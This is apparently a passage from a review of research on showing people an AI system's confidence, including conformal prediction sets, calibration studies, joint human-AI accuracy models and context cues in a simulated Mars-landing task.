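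One figure for a whole answer also doesn't show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used medical questions to compare displays of a language model's certainty at different levels of detail. Some participants used marks on individual words as an "attention guide" to what to check. Several others had trouble acting on the figures because, as one put it, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". Many participants checked the answers even when the display didn't include the model's certainty, because they knew that AI makes mistakes.

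### Sets of possible answers

A system can also show uncertainty by giving several possible answers. It might show a doctor "pneumonia" for a clear case and "pneumonia, heart failure or a blood clot" for an unclear one. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing these sets of answers so that they contain the right one at a rate the developer picks in advance.

The method starts with a classifier and some calibration cases, which are cases with known answers. The developer scores each case by subtracting the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer from 1. A score near 0 means the classifier strongly favoured the correct answer. If there are 99 calibration cases and the developer wants sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, the threshold is the 90th lowest score, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every answer with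 a probability above 15%. A case with one answer at 90% gets a set of one, while a case with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% gets a set of three.

These sets satisfy a coverage guarantee:

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate the developer has chosen, 0.1 in this example. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier will need larger sets. It requires new cases to come from the same mix as the calibration cases, and it applies only to average coverage across all cases. A system could achieve 90% coverage with sets that contain the right answer 97% of the time on the easiest four-fifths of cases and 62% on the rest. An operator who reads "90%" beside a hard case would then be too confident in the set.

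*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested conformal sets in a randomised trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The two kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

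Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than three fixed answers on all three tasks. On the emotion task, participants were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. The conformal sets were smaller on average, at 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their size showed how uncertain the model was. People did best when the set contained a single answer. In a follow-up with less efficient sets, the average size on the emotion task rose from 2.5 to 2.8 answers, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

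The participants also seemed to understand the guarantee. When it was 92%, for example, they picked an answer from the conformal set 92% of the time. But on two of the three tasks, the model's single best answer was more accurate than people using the sets. It was right on 67.2% of the Reddit comments, eight points more than the participants. People with conformal sets did better than the model alone only in the object task, and even there they tended to do worse than unaided people on objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

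The trial compared conformal sets with a fixed list, so it can't show whether the sets work better than one answer with a percentage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that sets don't show which of their members are more credible. With the 15% cut-off above, a patient with an 80% chance of pneumonia and a 17% chance of heart failure gets the same two-item set as one with chances of 50% and 45%. Someone who knows the probabilities can weigh them against the downsides of each treatment, but it is much less clear how a rational person should use the set.

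*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with single predictions in a large online experiment. On easy images, people were no more accurate with sets than with the model's top prediction, and sometimes less accurate. Sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small. But the standard guarantee of how often a set contains the correct label can fail on such images, so an operator might benefit from the shortlist without being able to rely on its stated rate.

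### Learning what an AI's figures mean

An operator who works with the same system for months might learn what its confidence figures mean, whatever their form. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can do this. Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether they were right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

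The AI was right in half the trials. Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. The table gives each version's median confidence when it was right and when it was wrong, calculated from the distributions the researchers used, and the share of trials that participants judged correctly.

| Version of the AI | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
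|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants adapted to the overconfident and underconfident versions as well as to the standard one. They initially accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation that converts the AI's displayed confidence c into the participant's own estimate v of the chance that the AI is right:

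log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The expression log(c / (1 − c)) is called the log-odds of c. It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. The equation is called linear-in-log-odds because it is a straight line in log-odds. The participant's baseline trust, b, raises or lowers every estimate, and w is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts the AI's stated confidence exactly, and someone with w = 0 ignores it.

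At the start, the average participant had a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69. They therefore read lower confidence levels as higher than displayed, treating 20% as about 41% and 50% as about 65%, but took 90% almost literally, as 89%.

After each trial, the participant compares the estimate with what happened. The result g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the surprise is δ = g − v. Both numbers then change in proportion to the surprise:

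new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w control how quickly the person adjusts, and each has one value for trials where the AI was right and another for trials where it was wrong. The update rule is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first developed to explain conditioning. Suppose the average new participant sees the overconfident AI make a mistake at 90% confidence. The participant had estimated an 0.89 chance that the AI was right, so the surprise is −0.89. With the learning rates for the overconfident AI, 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The next time the AI displays 90%, the participant will estimate 82% instead of 89%. A correct answer at 90% would have changed b and w much less, because the participant expected it.

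By the last trial with the overconfident AI, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9, and participants treated a displayed 60% as about a 32% chance of being right. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 for the first three versions. It had to rise well above 1 because even the standard AI was not strictly calibrated. With the distributions the researchers used, an answer shown at 70% was right more than 99% of the time. The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' individual judgements.

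People had much more trouble with reversed confidence. Li and Steyvers counted anyone whose accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower as a non-learner. With the reversed AI, 44% of participants were non-learners, compared with less than 15% for each of the other versions. The learners ended with an average w of −2.15, so they had learned to treat high confidence as a warning. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had stopped believing the figures but had not learned to use them in reverse. When the AI was wrong, learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as non-learners.

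A fully reversed cue would be unusual in practice, although Colombatto and Fleming note that some models become more confident as tasks get harder. Overconfidence is more common, and participants learned to correct for it within minutes. But they got feedback immediately after every judgement, which many jobs don't provide, so developers may not be able to rely on operators to adjust for poor calibration. A physician who treats a patient after a sepsis alarm may never find out whether the alarm was right, because the treatment may have prevented the illness. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with late or missing feedback.

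The experiment made learning easier in two other ways. First, the AI was wrong in half the trials, so participants saw about 25 mistakes in a session that took a median of nine minutes. An operator whose system is right 95% of the time would need about 500 cases to see as many. Second, the confidence figures were unusually informative. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of trials correctly, which corresponds to a discrimination above 0.99. Language models' confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones much less well. With a weaker signal, even an operator who reads the figures perfectly will often see confident answers turn out wrong and doubtful ones turn out right, so the operator learns less from each outcome about what the figures mean.

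### Calibrated and miscalibrated labels

Fregosi and colleagues studied how much a misleading confidence cue affects the accuracy of people who haven't been taught to correct for it. Their 184 participants solved 20 five-option logic puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. Between the first and final answers, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with what the researchers call calibrated confidence, but by only 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated confidence.

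The size of this gap depends on an unusual definition of calibration. Calibration normally describes a group of answers. If a system gives ten answers 30% confidence each, about three should be right, so a correct answer with low confidence doesn't indicate a fault. Fregosi and colleagues instead classified each answer separately. They called an answer calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The AI's answers were calibrated on eight puzzles, miscalibrated on seven, and given with medium confidence on the other five.

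A participant who accepted all high-confidence advice and rejected all low-confidence advice would have judged the AI correctly on all eight calibrated puzzles and incorrectly on all seven miscalibrated ones. The result therefore compares a perfect cue with a perfectly misleading one, whereas real systems fall somewhere in between. Each participant saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together, so over the whole session the high and low labels were correct on 8 of 15 puzzles, little better than chance.

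The study had no group that received the advice without a confidence label, so it can't show how much of the 20-point gain came from the label. The advice alone should have helped a good deal. In a pilot, people solved about 26% of the puzzles unaided, and a person at that level who accepted all the AI's answers would have reached 50%. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the gap.

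The experiment gives better evidence that people take labels at face value. One measure compares how often participants kept a wrong answer with how often they corrected it when the AI's advice was right, with 1 meaning that the two were equally common. It was 0.53 with high-confidence labels, so people mostly corrected their mistakes, but 5.96 with low-confidence labels, which led many participants to reject correct advice. Participants' ratings of the AI's usefulness also depended more on its stated confidence than on whether that confidence was justified. On a four-point scale, high-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, while calibrated advice averaged 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a confidence cue is accurate.

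## When showing confidence improves joint decisions

Showing people an AI's confidence can make them rely on it more selectively without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found more selective reliance but no improvement in decisions, though they had expected both.

The 72 participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with how many people out of 10 with that attribute earned over $50,000. Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more. For each one, they answered alone, saw some information about the AI, and then chose whether to keep their own answer or use the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each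 wrong one. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, shown as the number of times out of 10 that it was right about similar people. The researchers picked equal numbers of profiles from five bands of AI confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%.

Without the confidence cue, participants used the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. With the cue, they used it much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. Designers would hope for this pattern, and it appeared even among participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it. However, the cue made no significant difference to the accuracy of participants' final answers. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

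Zhang and colleagues think the cue failed to help because people and the AI found the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so the cue could change few decisions. Participants were also more likely to be wrong when the AI was unsure. On average they were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, though the gap was smaller when its confidence was low. A participant who rightly doubted the AI's answer therefore had no better one to replace it with.

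Participants also had little to gain from seeing the model's confidence. The model was well calibrated, so it was right about 55% of the time in the lowest band and 95% in the highest. Suppose participants had been right 65% of the time in every band. Their best policy would have been to use their own answers in the lowest band and the AI's in the others, for an accuracy of (65 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95) / 5 = 77%. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 75%, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a two-point difference.

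The researchers tried to give half of the participants knowledge that the AI lacked. These participants knew that their model ignored marital status, the most informative attribute. This made no significant difference to how often they used the AI's answers or to the effect of the cue. Leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary test cases only from 84% to 83%, so the extra attribute may not have given participants much of an advantage.

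In a second experiment, nine new participants saw an explanation instead of a confidence cue. A bar for each attribute showed how far it had pushed the prediction towards a high or low income. Zhang and colleagues compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen the AI's confidence and one that had seen only its prediction. The explanations didn't lead participants to rely on the AI more when it was surer, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People without training may not realise that a prediction is unsure when the bars in each direction nearly cancel out. Marital status often had the longest bar, which looks like a sensible reason for a prediction whether the model is sure or not. With such small groups, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit.

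### A model of joint accuracy

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers calculate how much a confidence cue could help someone who used it perfectly. The person's accuracy is c, and the AI's is θ. For each case, the person either keeps their own answer or accepts the AI's.

An AI's confidence tends to be higher when the AI is right. Li and Steyvers convert confidence to log-odds and assume that the values form one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. They call the distance between the two centres d, measured in standard deviations. If d is 0, confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score used earlier equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below x.

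Let s be the AI's confidence in a particular case, measured in standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves, and let logit(p) be the log-odds of p. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that the AI is right:

logit(θ) + d × s

The first term reflects the AI's overall accuracy. The second adjusts it for the case in hand, and the adjustment is larger when d is larger. The person should accept the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own. The switch point, s*, is where the two are equally likely to be right:

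s* = [logit(c) − logit(θ)] / d

The curve for right answers is centred at d/2, so the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point is Φ(r), where r = s* − d/2. The curve for wrong answers is centred at −d/2, so the share of wrong answers below the switch point is Φ(r + d). The person decides all the cases below the switch point and gets a fraction c of them right. The AI's answer stands in the remaining cases. Adding the two sources of correct decisions gives the joint accuracy:

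joint accuracy = c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(c) − logit(θ)] / d − d/2

The expression in the first square brackets is the share of cases the person decides. The table compares two AIs that could advise a person who is right 70% of the time.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy, θ | 75% | 80% |
| Separation of confidence, d | 2 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 0.92 | 0.64 |
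| r | −1.13 | −1.33 |
| Share of cases the person decides | 30% | 11% |
| AI's accuracy on those cases | 33% | 64% |
| Joint accuracy | 86% | 81% |

AI A is less accurate than AI B but works better with a person. The person decides the 30% of cases where AI A has low confidence and gets 70% of them right, while AI A would have gotten only a third right. This makes their joint accuracy 11 percentage points higher than AI A's alone. AI B's low-confidence answers are nearly as accurate as the person's, so replacing them adds less than one point.

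Li and Steyvers call this reversal an inversion. It can't happen if the person is only guessing, because they should then accept every answer, which makes joint accuracy equal to the AI's accuracy. Inversions may not be very common among real systems. Across 102 versions of older open language models on a reading test, accuracy and discrimination had a correlation of 0.84, so the more accurate model usually also had the more informative confidence.

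The formula has no term for calibration. Li and Steyvers assume that the person knows exactly how often the AI is right at each confidence level, so an AI that reports 90% confidence when it is right 80% of the time does no harm. Real operators have to learn these rates from experience, and calibration matters while they are learning.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

The model also assumes that the person is equally accurate whether the AI is sure or unsure. In Li and Steyvers's second version, the person's confidence varies from case to case, but independently of the AI's. In the income experiment, participants were less accurate when the AI was less confident.

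With AI A, the person decides 30% of cases. If those cases are also hard for the person, who gets only 50% of them right, joint accuracy drops from 86% to 80%, and AI A loses its advantage over AI B. If the person gets only 33% right, the pair does no better than AI A alone.

Yes-or-no decisions leave even less room for improvement. An AI that was right on only a third of its low-confidence cases could do better by reversing its answers on them. A well-calibrated classifier with two options already chooses the more likely one, so it is right at least half the time even when unsure. A physician deciding whether a patient has sepsis would have to do better than that on the system's most doubtful cases. AI A's low accuracy on doubtful cases is more realistic when there are many possible answers, such as a list of diagnoses.

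Researchers measure the overlap in mistakes with an error correlation, ρ. It is 0 when the AI's errors tell you nothing about the person's, and positive when the two tend to be wrong on the same cases. If the person's error rate is e₁ and the AI's is e₂, the probability that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use this formula in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* to work out how often a person and an AI will disagree. The table applies it to a person who is right 65% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time, the average accuracies in the income experiment. The correlations are illustrative because Zhang and colleagues didn't report one.

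| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the person right | Best possible joint accuracy | Accuracy when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 16% | 91% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 8% | 83% | 77% |
| 0.79 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 72% |

The pair would reach the best possible accuracy if the person always knew whose answer to use. With a correlation of 0.79, the person is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, so no confidence cue could raise joint accuracy above the AI's 75%.

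The last column shows the effect of a different mistake, treating correlated judgments as independent, which economists call correlation neglect. An operator who takes the AI's agreement as an independent second opinion would be 85% sure of a shared answer, but if the correlation is 0.4, that answer is right only 77% of the time. For instance, a physician and a sepsis model might both be reacting to the same misleading lactate result. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), correlation neglect can make people decide worse with an informative AI than without one.

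Joint decisions are more promising when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that some strategies then guarantee better decisions, even if the person doesn't know exactly how good each party's information is. An operator who examines the patient, or knows something that isn't in the database, is more likely to be in this position than one who works from the same table as the model.

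In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much combining human and AI answers could improve accuracy on harder and more varied work. More than 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini separately answered questions on expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, while the majority answer from several people was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even always picking the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to only about 78%.

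Xu and colleagues then let a rule choose between the two answers, using the recalibrated confidence of each. Joint accuracy rose 0.4 points to 69.3%. The gain was small because the AI's confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers. Misreading can't explain the result, since nobody had to read a display in this test. People also struggled where the AI did. On a subset of questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people only 28.4%.

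For that subset, the researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy to 38.3%, just above the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI got right, but the 5-point rise on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant. The extra help mostly let people adopt the AI's correct answers. Specialists might have caught more of its mistakes than the online workers did, but GPT-5-mini is well behind the leading models of late 2026, and a stronger AI would make fewer mistakes for people to catch.

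### Experiments in which confidence helped

Li and Steyvers tested their prediction with 110 people. Participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and picked the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer before learning the correct colour. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs. The last column gives the result of the formula above for each group's unaided accuracy.

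| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | Participants alone | Participants with AI | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four AIs with equal accuracy, better discrimination led to better final decisions, and participants came within four points of the formula's prediction. The least accurate AI, which was right no more often than the participants, helped them as much as the best of the others. Participants using it significantly outperformed those using any of the three AIs that had higher accuracy but lower discrimination. Their final accuracy was 21 points higher than they or the AI achieved alone.

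The task suited the theory well. Every animation had 150 dots of the most common colour and 100 of each of the others, so there were no especially hard cases on which both the person and the AI would tend to fail. The largest gains came from an AI whose discrimination was almost perfect, well above the 0.70 to 0.85 usual for language models on factual questions. Participants whose AI had a discrimination of 0.76 did only two points better than those whose AI gave uninformative confidence. Everyone saw a confidence figure, so the experiment shows that informative confidence is better than uninformative confidence, but it doesn't show how either compares with showing none.

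Behzad and colleagues did include people who saw no confidence, and they used a real model, the random forest that predicts Californians' incomes. Their 272 participants also predicted these incomes, in 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus. The AI was right in 80% of cases. After each decision, participants learned whether they were correct.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
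|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's advice | 79.0% |
| Advice, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Advice and the AI's confidence in each answer | 82.5% |
| Advice and the AI's accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

With the AI's advice alone, participants scored slightly below the 80% accuracy they would have reached by accepting every answer. Telling them the AI's overall accuracy barely helped. Both cues that varied from case to case raised average accuracy above 80%.

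The evidence for this gain is only suggestive. Behzad and colleagues tested each group only against participants who had no AI, and found a significant improvement with both case-by-case cues. Designers need a comparison with advice alone. Participants shown the confidence cue scored 3.5 points higher than those given only advice. That is about twice the standard error implied by the spread of scores in the paper, so the difference is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

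The evidence on how participants used the cues is clearer. The researchers chose the cases so that the cue was misleadingly high for about half of the AI's mistakes and suitably low for the rest. The next table shows how the odds of accepting the AI's answer changed relative to participants who saw only the advice. A value of 2 means that the ratio of acceptances to rejections doubled.

| Kind of case | With the AI's confidence | With its accuracy for similar individuals |
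|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI wrong, cue misleadingly high | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| AI wrong, cue suitably low | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Participants followed the cues in all three situations. When the AI was wrong, the extra acceptances and extra rejections roughly cancelled out, and neither cue significantly changed how often people accepted wrong advice overall. Joint accuracy rose mainly because participants accepted more of the correct advice. Since the AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases, reducing under-reliance improved accuracy more than it would with a less accurate system.

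Behzad and colleagues slightly prefer the figure for similar individuals, because participants who saw it were less likely to accept overconfident mistakes. But participants' results on the AI's mistakes did not differ significantly between the two cues, and the group that saw plain confidence scored a point higher overall. The researchers also chose cases where both cues were above 80% or both were below it, so there was little chance for the cues to lead to different decisions.

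It isn't certain why the cue helped here and not in the earlier income experiment. Behzad and colleagues' participants were nearly as accurate as their AI (78% against 80%), so their own answers were more often worth keeping when it was unsure. They also saw the advice before answering, so nobody can check whether they shared the AI's mistakes. The groups were also larger, with about 55 people each, so a difference of a few points was more likely to show up.

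The best evidence from professionals comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, and the other 15 saw its confidence continually updated as they flew.

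Pilots who saw the system's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't produce the result they wanted, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. Unlike the census participants, these pilots could feel and see how the aircraft responded. A drop in the system's confidence could prompt them to check that evidence, and they had the training to act on it.

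The cue also had a drawback. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which discusses the pilot study, notes that many of the pilots made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice. That is a mistake whenever the advice is still more likely to be right than the pilot's own judgement. In Li and Steyvers' terms, these pilots had a switch point but had set it without considering how accurate the system was below it. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, on uncrewed vehicles, confidence information changed people's reliance but brought no net benefit.

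### When people don't use the figures

A confidence cue sometimes fails even when it is informative and the person has independent knowledge. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. An automated aid, right 93% of the time, gave its answer before the image appeared. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number showing the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second, it gave only a colour. The third experiment also awarded points for correct answers. Each experiment had between 36 and 40 participants.

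The aid improved people's decisions in every experiment. Bartlett and McCarley used d′ to measure how well people's final decisions told blue images from orange ones, where 0 is chance and 5 is nearly perfect. (The d above applies to the AI's confidence instead.) With the number, d′ rose by 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the third. With the colour alone, it rose by 0.55, so there was no sign that adding the number helped.

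People were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% with the aid. They would have scored 93% by accepting its answer every time, and higher still by using the number. The researchers generated the aid's evidence from the correct colour alone, so a low number didn't mean that the image was hard for a person. Someone who kept their own answer for the 15% of images with the lowest numbers, and followed the aid on the rest, could have expected to be right about 96% of the time. Shared errors therefore can't explain why people with the aid reached only 90%.

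Bartlett and McCarley compared their participants with several simple strategies. Accepting the aid's answer in a random 93% of disagreements came closest to matching participants' overall performance, but it didn't fit their pattern of blue and orange answers. A better description is that participants required less evidence to choose the colour the aid suggested, but didn't lower that requirement as much as the aid's reliability justified.

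Participants may have ignored the aid's numbers to save effort. Combining two sources perfectly requires knowing how reliable each one is and weighting them on every trial. Bartlett and McCarley doubt that this difficulty fully explains the result, since participants would also have done well by weighting the sources equally or by simply deferring to the aid when its number was high. Even reading the number and remembering it until the image appeared took some effort, and participants may have decided that the likely benefit was too small to justify it.

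They wouldn't have been far wrong, because in the researchers' models, perfect use of the number would have added only about 0.3 in d′, or roughly one percentage point in accuracy, over perfect use of the colour alone. A comparison of the first two experiments can't rule out a benefit of up to 0.27. So the results count against perfect use of the number, but people could have used it a little without the experiments detecting it.

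*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested the same task with the aid's evidence shown as a raw number, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal description, and words combined with a visual display. Performance was similar in every format and well short of the ideal. The unfamiliar scale might have put people off, since few would know what "2.14" meant, but changing the wording or adding graphics didn't solve the problem in this task. Those changes may help in others.

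Other experiments with graded alerts have had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley cite several in which people did better with four-level alarms, or with a search aid that ranked possible targets, than with a plain yes or no, and others that found no advantage. How often the aid is wrong may explain part of the difference. Li and Steyvers' participants saw an AI make at least 34 mistakes in 100 trials, compared with about seven for a 93%-reliable aid, so they had good reason to pay attention to its confidence and many chances to learn what it meant.

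Later work supports the idea that people waste more of an aid's potential as it improves. The experiments in Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People made better decisions with the two more reliable aids, but came closer to the ideal with less reliable ones. Coming close to the ideal is easier with a poor aid, because the ideal way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, varied both the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. It again found that aided decisions consistently fell short of the ideal, and that people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

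## Showing the task conditions the AI works from

A confidence cue can show operators that an answer is doubtful, but it doesn't help them find a better one. A context cue might help, because it lets them assess the case themselves and compare their conclusion with the AI's. A physician who knows that a patient's pulse, temperature and lactate are all normal can question a red card without knowing anything about the neural network behind it.

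Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022), in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, describe the problem using a four-step model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide and act. Observing means collecting data, and orienting means working out what the data mean. An advisory AI usually takes over both steps and then recommends a decision. The operator joins at the third step, as a safety check on a process they haven't seen. Showing operators the task conditions first lets them start from the situation instead of working backwards to it from a recommendation and its explanation. It is also practical, because the AI's inputs already exist and a designer can display them without access to the model's inner workings, which the manufacturer may keep secret.

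The researchers' goal is shared situation awareness, in which team members have the same understanding of the information they all need. But the operator and the AI may then make the same mistakes, as when both react to a misleading lactate result. Context can help operators notice when an AI misuses good data, but to catch bad data they need to know where the data came from and how old it is.

### Landing a probe on Mars

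Srivastava and her colleagues tested the idea in four studies with the same simulated task. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, who must decide whether to land a probe. An "AI Mission Computer" assessed each landing alongside them. In the full version of the task, each landing had three decision points:

1. The participant looked at three screens, which showed the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing site, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe or risky, and then saw the computer's judgement.
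2. The computer proposed a path to the surface, with six charts describing it. The participant decided whether to execute the landing or abort it.
3. The computer revealed whether it would execute or abort, and the participant made the final decision.

In slides on the first study, Srivastava and Feigh (2022) give examples of the conditions. Coverage by two satellites was bad, three was okay and five was great, and the weather ranged from no risk to high risk. The six charts showed the probe's speed against its altitude; its heating rate, total heat load and acceleration over time; its course in latitude and longitude; and a "landing confidence". Shading marked the safe, risky and dangerous zones on each chart.

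A third of the participants skipped the first decision point and never saw the conditions. They still had all six charts, so the experiments compare more information with less rather than with none. Another third only looked at the three screens, and the rest also answered a question about each one, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Half of each group also had to mark every chart as good, bad or maybe, which made six groups of 15 people.

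The participants were novices recruited online. They watched training videos, completed six practice landings, and had to reach a set standard before the ten landings that counted. They had no time limit. The researchers scripted the Mission Computer's answers to control exactly when it was right, so it wasn't a working AI.

### When the AI is always right

The first study had 90 participants and a computer that never made a mistake. When participants made their own decision at the second decision point, those who hadn't seen the conditions usually agreed with the computer in 60–85% of landings, while those who had seen them agreed in 80–95%. The effect of context was statistically significant (p = 0.0001, the probability of differences at least this large if context had no effect). Since the computer was always right, participants who had seen the conditions also made better decisions on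 their own.

However, the advantage disappeared once participants saw the computer's recommendation. Final agreement was about 90% with or without context, with no significant difference (p = 0.93). The abstract says that better awareness "improves the human's overall performance", but the paper's conclusion reports "no significant improvement in the final team performance". The abstract's claim holds only for the decisions people made before they saw the recommendation. An operator who always receives advice from a perfect AI would gain nothing measurable from the extra screens.

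The experiment does not support the abstract's further claim that context reduced over-reliance. The claim is based on participants without context changing their decisions to match the computer's more often. But the computer never gave wrong advice, so nobody could over-rely on it, and every such change corrected a mistake. Participants without context also had more mistakes to correct, because they started further below 90%.

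Participants who saw the conditions also learned whether the computer rated those conditions safe or risky, and that rating was always correct. Part of the improvement in people's own decisions may have come from the rating rather than from the three screens. The study can't separate the effect of seeing the weather from the effect of knowing the rating.

### When the AI fails in certain weather

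A better test of context is whether it helps people reject bad advice. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports the first study again alongside a second one, in which 90 new participants worked with a computer that was right in only 60% of landings. It failed in specific weather conditions, which the researchers didn't disclose. The weather marked the computer's error boundary, much like the blue squares in Bansal and colleagues' box game, but only participants who saw the weather conditions could use that boundary.

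The researchers note that an ideal participant would agree with this computer 60% of the time. But a participant can also agree 60% of the time and decide badly. Suppose the computer is right in six of ten landings. Someone who accepts the six correct recommendations and rejects the four wrong ones makes no mistakes. Someone who accepts three correct recommendations and three wrong ones also agrees 60% of the time, but makes only four correct decisions. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of awareness or performance when the AI makes mistakes.

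| | AI always right | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Own decision matched the AI's, without context | 60–85% | 60–75% |
| Own decision matched the AI's, with context | 80–95% | 55–70% |
| Effect of context on that match | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.21 |
| Effect on final agreement, all landings | p = 0.93 | p = 0.08 |
| Effect on final agreement when the AI was wrong | No such landings | p = 0.0006 |

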